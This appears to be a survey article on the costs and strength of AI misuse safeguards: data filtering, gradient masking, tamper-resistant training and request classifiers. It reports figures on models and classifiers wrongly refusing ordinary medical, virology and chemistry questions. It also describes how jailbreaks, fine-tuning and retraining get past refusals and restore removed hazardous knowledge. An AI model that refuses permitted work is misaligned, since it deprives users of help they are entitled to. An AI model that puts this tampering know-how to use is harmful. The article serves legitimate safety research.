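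- an article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Wrongly removing one review of Crohn's disease does no harm if a hundred others remain, and basic biology is repeated all over the web. Specialised knowledge is more easily lost because fewer documents contain it. Some of the loss is deliberate. The WMDP questions cover research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy, so a model would lose knowledge useful to gene therapists even if the filter made no mistakes.

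### Measuring the loss next door

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect on neighbouring fields directly. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. A narrow filter removed only articles classed as biology, while a broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

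Each loss is expressed as a compute penalty. If a filtered model predicts medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 93% of the compute, the penalty is 7%. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better.

| Subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (the target) | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% |

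Scores on general subjects rose because articles about them replaced the deleted ones, so an average across all subjects might even have risen. The 7% loss is the more informative of the two in neighbouring fields because the narrow filter left the medical and chemical articles in place. The loss therefore comes from the missing biology, which helps a model learn medicine. Shilov and colleagues expect a larger loss if a filter catches all the biology.

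The broad filter caused a much greater loss and gave almost no extra protection, at least by this measure. But these were small models that predicted encyclopaedia text, and nobody has shown that a doctor asking questions would notice a 7% penalty.

### Filtering words instead of documents

If a composer's biography includes one paragraph on his heart surgery, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole biography. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered only the medical tokens, using a classifier that judges each token in context. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

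Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, as a stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from related harmless knowledge. They used models with 521 million weights and varied the strictness of each filter, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that were equally poor at medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering, which shows that part of the damage from document filtering is avoidable.

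They then trained models with 1.8 billion weights, using one setting for each filter. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. They often answered free-text health questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A user with no medical training might not recognise subtler errors, so a filtered model needs a way to indicate that it can't help.

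Rathi and Radford found another drawback of document filtering when they trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often.

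### The effect of model size

Filtering has a larger relative effect as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Both gaps were smaller in smaller models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. The burden of filtering does not seem to grow with model size for most users, but it does for people who work in a removed subject, because unfiltered models keep improving in that subject while filtered models hardly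 improve.

Larger models may also need stricter filters. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as the model grows. A filter that misses a fixed share of harmful documents could therefore eventually let enough through to influence the model as the training data grows. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively, given enough training, if the developer lowers its threshold. But a lower threshold also deletes more harmless text, which would make the model worse in neighbouring fields. The disagreement remains open because the largest models in any of these experiments are far smaller than today's leading ones.

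### Weights that can be deleted

Selective gradient masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues propose, leaves the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. They reserve roughly 2 to 3% of each layer for biology and treat three groups of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
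- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, and most of the biology goes with them.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text tends to change them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

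On Wikipedia, masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter, with a penalty of 99%. An unfiltered model could therefore catch up with 1% of the computing, rather than the 5% that a penalty of 95% implies. But masking also had a penalty of 38% in medicine, chemistry and environment, compared with 7% for the narrow filter, and a penalty of 5% in general subjects, where both filters produced gains. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking still offers the better trade-off, because it leaves less knowledge of biology at any given level of skill in neighbouring fields. Their results do show less biology at equal skill, but masking takes more training to reach that skill, so with equal computing a medical student would be better off with the narrow filter.

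Masking can also produce two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted users and one without the reserved weights for everyone else. The standard settings work poorly for this because even the complete model has an 85% penalty in biology. Looser masking lowers that penalty to 30%, but it also lowers the public model's penalty to 88%. Vetted users therefore get a model that is weaker at biology than ordinary training would produce, and the public model retains more biology knowledge than it does under the standard settings.

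Roland and colleagues developed a related method with a separate module for each risky subject. They trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Virology text always trained the virology module but trained the shared weights only half the time. The developer can then switch the modules on or off for each customer. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering.

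In a smaller test on children's stories, the modular model performed almost as well as filtered models. Its penalty was 6% on general stories and 5% on the story topics it was meant to keep, compared with 4% on both for filtered models. Roland and colleagues report similar results for the 800-million-weight model. If these results hold at larger sizes, a virologist could keep a capable model that the public doesn't have, with little loss of performance for either.

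Both methods protect a model only after the developer deletes the part of the network set aside for the risky knowledge. Anyone who steals the complete weights still gets all of that knowledge. The reduced version is much safer to release. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain their reduced model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring it to the level of an unfiltered model. A broadly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Roland and colleagues tested their modules against retraining on only about half a million tokens, which is a much weaker attack.

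### A token that unlocks the answers

Token inoculation leaves hazardous knowledge in the model but trains the model to answer hazardous questions only when a secret token is present. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) further train a finished model on papers about risky biology, with the token in front of each hazardous sentence. They then train it on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token and the answer, and on 500 of the same questions without the token and with a refusal. In normal use the token is absent, so the model should refuse such questions.

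They tested models from three families. The MMLU figures cover biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 → 17.9 | 79.7 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 → 26.4 | 75.8 → 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 → 17.4 | 63.9 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8 → 30.2 | 71.9 → 56.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 → 22.1 | 73.2 → 74.1 |

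Scores can fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues highlight that the method keeps 93% of the original MMLU score, but that result is for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama and the smallest Qwen model kept only 78%.

The benefit to legitimate users is clearest in virology. With the method, Qwen2.5-14B refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after plain refusal training on the same refusals. When the model had to write its own answers, it refused 30% of those questions with the method and 48% after plain refusal training. A virologist would still find a refusal rate of 20 to 30% hard to work with. Lee and colleagues compared the method with unlearning and refusal training but not with data filtering, so there is no direct comparison of how much the method and filtering each take from users.

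Knowing the token does not help an ordinary user get past the model's refusals. When the researchers typed it into the questions, the model refused 88.8% of the time, slightly more than the 86.3% without it. The token works at the start of the model's own reply, where an ordinary user cannot put it. Someone who controls the provider's software or holds the weights can. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers with the weights from the threats they consider. The method therefore suits a closed service and offers little protection for an open-weight model.

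### Does a model need the knowledge to refuse well?

Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers to the questions it should refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. If their hypothesis is right, filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data could lead models to wrongly refuse more harmless questions.

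Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this, since their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. But the two experiments tested different distinctions. A model trained without medical text can recognise the whole subject as unfamiliar. Within medicine, Rathi and Radford's filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering may therefore work well when a developer is willing to give up an entire field, and badly when the model has to refuse some virology questions and answer others.

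## Tamper-resistant training for models with public weights

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a harmful ability suppressed after someone else retrains the model. The best-known method, from 2024, lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by about 10 points, and outside testers later measured a larger loss on a harder test. Some newer methods have much smaller reported losses but have offered little protection in demanding tests. For others, the developers have not measured the loss.

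This safeguard can also burden people who download a model to adapt it. Three research teams found that a protected model could still learn harmless material, but the material they chose was far from the forbidden subject.

### Why public weights change the problem

A company that runs its own model can correct a classifier's mistakes and cut off an abusive customer. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier, and the developer can't recall the copy if a safeguard fails. So any protection has to be in the weights, which the downloader can also change.

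Refusal training is easy to undo in this way. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. For every model, at least one form of tampering made it answer harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more likely to answer such requests.

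Retraining is also cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most developers of leading open-weight models do not report testing whether their models resist retraining. The only exception the paper identifies is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Retraining is one of the main reasons people want open weights, so a defence that blocked all of it would hurt legitimate users. A hospital, for example, can adapt a model to its own records without sending them to another company. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes two conditions for legitimate users in its definition of a good defence. The protected model should do harmless tasks about as well as before (stability), and it should learn new harmless tasks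 about as quickly and as well as an unprotected model (trainability).

### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates retraining over and over while the developer still controls the model. To remove hazardous knowledge, it works as follows:

1. Suppress the knowledge with an initial safeguard, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values.
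2. Simulate an attacker who trains the current weights on hazardous text for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. At several points in that simulated training, compute the change to the weights that would most hinder the attacker.
4. Go back to the weights from before the simulated attack and apply those changes, along with one that preserves performance on harmless text. This is one step of the outer loop.
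5. Repeat from step 2, for 750 outer steps in all.

Writing attack(θ) for the weights θ after simulated retraining, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ),

where the average is over different simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacker has failed. L_retain is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to those it had after step 1. The two λs set how much each goal counts. The formula measures the attacker's progress after retraining but measures harmless ability only before it, so nothing in it rewards a model that can learn harmless material well after release.

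An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, which would take too much computation for a large model. TAR instead computes the gradient at the retrained weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding high entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, than by maximizing the attacker's loss. When they maximized the loss, it rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell again. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its entropy reaches its maximum of log 128,256, or about 11.8, when every token is equally likely. If a model stays near that maximum throughout the simulated attack, its predictions are still close to random when the attack ends.

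### The loss of general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and then retrained the result in up to 26 ways. The table compares TAR with RMU, the unlearning method that misdirects activations. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Knowledge removed | MMLU, unrelated subjects | WMDP, original model | WMDP after TAR | WMDP after TAR and retraining | WMDP after RMU and retraining |
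|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

TAR resisted tampering far better than RMU, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 1.2 for RMU. These scores exclude subjects related to the removed knowledge, so the loss fell on people asking about subjects such as law or history. The scores don't show how much more a biologist would lose.

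The initial safeguard caused much of the loss in the biology experiment, lowering MMLU from 67.3% to 59.7%. The simulated attacks lowered it by another 5 points. RMU suppressed the same knowledge almost as well before retraining and lowered MMLU by only 1.5 points, so using RMU as the initial safeguard might have made TAR less damaging. Tamirisa and colleagues did not report results for that combination.

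The weight given to tamper resistance in training, λ_TR, controlled a trade-off between protection and general ability. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the hazardous biology score after retraining from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered MMLU from 62.5% to 54.7%. MMLU fell by more than 1.5 points for each point of added protection.

TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After retraining, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests under attack, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Before any retraining, it was also easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests, complying with 31.4% of them compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model.

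Hossain and colleagues later tested a TAR model released by its developers. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the unprotected model. Failure to follow the required answer format explained 8 points of the difference, and the rest came from wrong answers. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some other defences, including CTRL and T-Vaccine, did worse. These two cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, and retraining still made the models answer harmful requests. Poorly chosen settings cause part of such losses. When Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, the models lost less ability in five of six cases. With one of the defences, Booster, the loss on one model fell from 14 points to 8. No setting they tried withstood full-strength retraining.

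### Representation noising

Representation noising is designed to remove the information inside a model that an attacker's training would build on. Its training objective makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, keeps it good at predicting harmless ones, and pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. The noise is meant to reach every layer, because changes confined to the last few are easy to reverse.

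This barely reduced general ability. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues applied it to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, the model's MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and none of its scores on six other benchmarks fell by more than 2 points.

Representation noising withstood retraining on the kind of harmful questions used to build it, but its developers acknowledge that a different set of harmful questions or stronger retraining could defeat it. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a model with representation noising complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after retraining, about the same as a model with ordinary refusal training. The 1-point loss is therefore not evidence that strong tamper resistance requires only a small loss in performance.

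### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient sealing, a method that aims to stop a model from later learning a specified ability, even one it doesn't have yet. The method uses the gates in a model's layers, which are small units that control how much of a signal passes through.

Training can adjust the weights feeding a gate only to the extent that the gate's output responds to changes in its input. In the models tested, this response is 0.5 at an input of 0, but its size falls to about 0.05 at −4 and about 0.001 at −9. If forbidden text always produces a strongly negative input at a gate, training on that text hardly changes the weights feeding that gate.

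To choose the gates, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on samples of forbidden text and notes which gates' inputs rise most. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains them with three goals: suppress forbidden answers, preserve ordinary performance and push the chosen gates' inputs below a threshold. In symbols, the penalty for an input u and a threshold τ is

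max(0, u − τ)²,

averaged over the chosen gates and the forbidden text. With τ = −4, an input of −1 gives a penalty of 9 and an input of −5 gives none.

Li, Wang and colleagues adjusted every defence in their main comparison to keep at least 95% of the original model's general score. This is a fair way to compare protection, but it limits the loss in advance, and their results tables omit the actual losses. The model they used on WMDP scores about 58.5% on MMLU, so it could have lost almost 3 points and still met the 95% threshold.

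The researchers tested prevention on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. The models had learned about 180 of these authors, and the researchers tried to stop them from learning about the other 20. The table shows how much of the forbidden answers each model could reproduce after five passes of retraining. The score is the share of an answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake.

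| Model | No defence | Sealed using other facts about the same authors | Sealed using the attacker's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

The middle column is the more realistic one, since a developer won't know exactly what an attacker will use. Sealing gave the two larger models almost no protection there. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

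On hazardous biology, a model with tamper-resistant training scored 34.1% after retraining, compared with 65.4% for an undefended one. A model trained only with RMU, an unlearning method, scored 34.8% in the same test, so tamper-resistant training showed little advantage over RMU there.

### ALMPU and an unmeasured loss

Tian and Zhou (2026) also tested RMU on Zephyr-7B but got a very different result. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, retraining on just 50 examples restored almost all of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU had removed. The two teams may have applied RMU differently, but Li, Wang and colleagues' retraining was probably too mild to distinguish strong defences from weak ones.

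Tian and Zhou's own method, ALMPU, adds tamper resistance to RMU. It focuses on attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. The developer first finds the heads most involved in processing hazardous text. Training then alternates between an ordinary RMU step and a step that adjusts small additions to those heads' outputs to bring back the original model's answers. The idea is that if knowledge stays suppressed despite these additions, it should also be harder to restore by retraining.

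| Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | RMU | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| After unlearning | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| After retraining on 10 examples | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| After retraining on 50 examples | 63.9% | 57.8% |

ALMPU delayed the recovery, but 50 examples restored about 80% of the lost score. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU score or other measure of general ability, so their results don't show what legitimate users would give up for that delay.

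### Customizing a protected model

Like a model trained on filtered data, a tamper-resistant model may be hard to adapt for legitimate work close to the forbidden subject. The studies of these four methods tested harmless fine-tuning as follows.

| Method | Harmless material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Economics | Economics scores rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the model protected for biology, and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the one protected for chemistry |
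| Representation noising | Five tasks that turn data into text | Final scores within 0.01 of the unprotected model's, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Gradient sealing | Economics | Final loss within 0.005 of the unprotected model's, for three small models |
| ALMPU | None | Learning of harmless tasks not measured |

The results for representation noising and gradient sealing are more informative because the researchers also gave an unprotected model the same training. Tamirisa and colleagues did not make this comparison, so an ordinary Llama model might have gained more than 5 points from the same economics texts. Li, Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy on economics questions. Two of their sealed models improved and ended within half a point of the unprotected versions. The third got slightly worse, but so did its unprotected version.

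Economics has little to do with weapons biology or the lives of invented authors, so these tests show that the methods don't block learning in general, but not how they would affect someone working on a subject close to the forbidden one. A better test would fine-tune protected and unprotected models on a subject such as vaccine research and compare how much each learned.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR resisted retraining on hazardous material, the retrained model's general ability was also low. They consider this acceptable when an attacker retrains the model, but warn that legitimate users would have to keep such material out of their data or risk "poor performance". A hospital laboratory that included a few hundred papers on a dangerous pathogen in its training data might therefore end up with a model that was worse overall, and might not know why, since the developer's list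 of forbidden texts may not be public.

Tamper resistance could also benefit people who customize models, because many of them want to keep the original safeguards. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a defence called CRL reduced harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, with almost no loss on MMLU-Pro. It made no real difference against deliberate attacks, but it may be enough for a company that only wants to avoid accidentally breaking its chatbot's refusals.

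### Why removing information is not a guarantee

Removing all information about a forbidden task from a model doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need a lot of training to teach it that task. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved this in October 2026 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which measures information by how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper includes an example in which the released model reveals nothing about the task, yet one training step restores the ability completely.

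Suppose a model has a single weight, which it multiplies by an input of either +1 or −1. The forbidden task is to return the input unchanged, so a weight of 1 would solve it. The developer releases the model with the weight set to 0, so its output is 0 for every input and gives no information about the right answer. But training on any example of the task pushes the weight upwards, and one step of the right size moves it from 0 to 1, which makes every answer correct.

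The same thing can happen when the developer has filtered the training data. Suppose the model has a second weight for a useful task, and the developer trains only that weight, on harmless data. The harmful examples have had no effect on the released weights, but one training step on the first weight would still enable the model to do the forbidden task. In both versions, the input already contained everything the task required, so training only had to connect it to the output.

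Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. Two models with different weights can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds when retrained. The filtered model reached 58.5% on the biology questions used to retrain it. When the researchers first adjusted its weights, using little compute and leaving its answers unchanged, it reached 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%.

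They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. On questions held out of the retraining, the adjustment raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. They also used only 293 training steps, while O'Brien and colleagues had used up to 10,000. The experiment does show that the measured advantage of filtering depends partly on how the weights happen to be arranged.

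Despite the proof, filtering and unlearning could still slow an attacker down in practice, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues acknowledge. But removing information from a model doesn't guarantee protection, even when the developer has given up some of the model's general ability to do it. A guarantee would also have to limit how fast further training can change the model's behaviour, and unless that limit applied only to the forbidden task, it would slow legitimate customization too.

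## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Unlike tamper-resistant training, classifiers do not weaken the main model, but they can block legitimate requests, delay answers and make a service more expensive. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Between early 2025 and January 2026, the extra computing they required fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and the reported refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design reduced the computing. The fall in refusals is harder to interpret because Anthropic measured the two rates under different conditions, and neither rate measures how often the classifiers block working chemists.

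### From written rules to a working classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the first generation:

1. **Write the rules.** A document called a constitution lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. In the example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the method, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
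2. **Generate examples.** A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests and answers for each kind of content. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. **Vary the wording.** Language models translate and rephrase the examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject and not particular phrases.
4. **Add ordinary requests.** These come from contractors, not from customers' conversations.
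5. **Train the classifier.** The developer fine-tunes a language model, usually smaller than the one it will guard, to tell the two kinds of content apart.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content. For chemical weapons, it includes school chemistry, the colours of fireworks and the safe storage of chemicals. The training data also label some unrelated crimes, such as counterfeiting money, as outside the classifier's scope. Adding such examples to training data that already included ordinary requests improved the classifier's robustness to attack by more than 40%. They show the classifier the boundary between permitted and restricted content, which refusal training often fails to do. Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that an early version blocked, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

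The first system had two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer, updating its score after each token the model wrote and stopping the answer if the score went too high. This let users see text immediately, but a false positive could cut off an answer partway through.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. With a high threshold for blocking, its classifier might block 900 of the malicious requests and 1,000 legitimate ones. With a lower threshold, it might block 950 malicious requests and 5,000 legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold would therefore block 50 more malicious requests and 4,000 more legitimate ones.

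To decide whether that is worthwhile, let q be the chance that a request is malicious, H the harm that blocking a malicious request would avert, and L the loss to a legitimate user from a wrongful refusal. Blocking averts qH on average and costs (1 − q)L, so the service should block when

qH > (1 − q)L.

In this example, 1 request in 10,000 is malicious. If the service knew nothing else about a request, blocking it would be justified only if the harm averted by blocking a malicious request (H) were more than 9,999 times the loss from refusing a legitimate one (L). If a wrongful refusal wastes ten minutes, the averted harm would have to be worse than about 69 days of wasted time. The harm from helping with a nerve agent could easily exceed that, but the harm from helping someone guess a neighbour's wifi password probably would not.

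A classifier makes the condition easier to meet by picking out requests with a higher q. At the lower threshold, the service blocks 950 malicious requests and 5,000 legitimate ones, so q among blocked requests is about 16% and the condition holds if H is more than 5.3 times L. But whether to lower the threshold depends on the additional requests this would block. They include 80 legitimate requests for every malicious one, so lowering it is worthwhile only if H is more than 80 times L.

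H should count only the harm that blocking prevents. If an attacker can find the same answer in a library, H is small even if the crime is terrible. A developer therefore has reason to set different thresholds for different subjects, with higher ones for information that is already easy to get.

Developers rarely know q, H or L, so they use substitutes. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead weighted each kind of error when they built classifiers for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. The weight was 50 for flagging ordinary requests, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless security questions. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as 25 on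 harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to error rates, each one combines how common that kind of request is with how bad the mistake would be. Choosing them also meant deciding that security workers should bear more of the false positives than other users.

L depends on what happens after a flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic safeguard in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate would be high for refusals, but here the user has already received the answer. Innocent users lose some privacy if a person reads their conversations. The safeguard also runs too late to withhold the answer from an attacker.

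### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first prototype classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service, which made them useless as a product. An improved version in early 2025 covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a public trial that February, one participant still found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

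The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic described this rise as not statistically significant, but it had calculated a separate margin of error for each refusal rate. Classifiers can add refusals but can't remove the model's own. If both rates came from the same set of answers, a paired analysis would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points, so the small rise was probably real.

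The classifiers increased computing by 23.7%. In a sample of real traffic, the average request was 19,323 tokens long, including any earlier conversation and documents, and the average answer was 607. The classifier that checked requests processed about 32 times as much text as the one that checked answers. Most of the increase came from having a second, less computationally demanding model process long requests that the main model was already processing.

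### The January 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid most of that second reading. Their system uses a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of the text. The model computes these numbers anyway while it works, and the probe only has to multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results. The system works as follows:

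1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger a flag.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the request and the answer together.
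4. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
5. If the final score is too high, the service refuses.

The scores are logarithms of odds, so 0 means an even chance that the exchange is harmful, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the stronger classifier gives −3. The final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, slightly less than an even chance. If the service blocked only exchanges scoring above 0, the user would get the answer, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

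Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard normally scores real requests without acting on them. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the stronger classifier, and the system marked about 50 for refusal. The stronger classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four designs. The last column counts serious weaknesses that hired testers found, per million attempts.

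| System | Computing relative to the first design | Refused in real traffic | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| January 2026 system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The January system is by far the cheapest to run, but it refused requests slightly more often than the two designs before it. The evidence that it protects better is thin, because its score rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the first design, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

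### Why the cascade is cheap

A cascade is a series of classifiers in which a cheap one decides what the expensive one sees. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate its cost as

total cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless requests that reach the second. They ignore harmful requests because these are such a small part of real traffic.

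Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger classifier takes 20% as much compute as generating the answer. Running it on every exchange would add 20%. If only 5.5% of exchanges reach it, it adds 0.055 × 20% = 1.1%. The probe adds almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

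Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% overhead if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

The formula also explains the saving over the two-stage design without a probe. The first stage of that design was a separate model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the same illustrative figure as before, the first stage adds 6.7% to compute and the second adds 2%, for a total of 8.7%. Replacing the first stage with a probe reduces the total to 1.1%, a factor of about eight, which matches the reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

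Other researchers have had similar results. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a cascade did about as well as the strongest large classifier, but no better, using a fraction of the computing.

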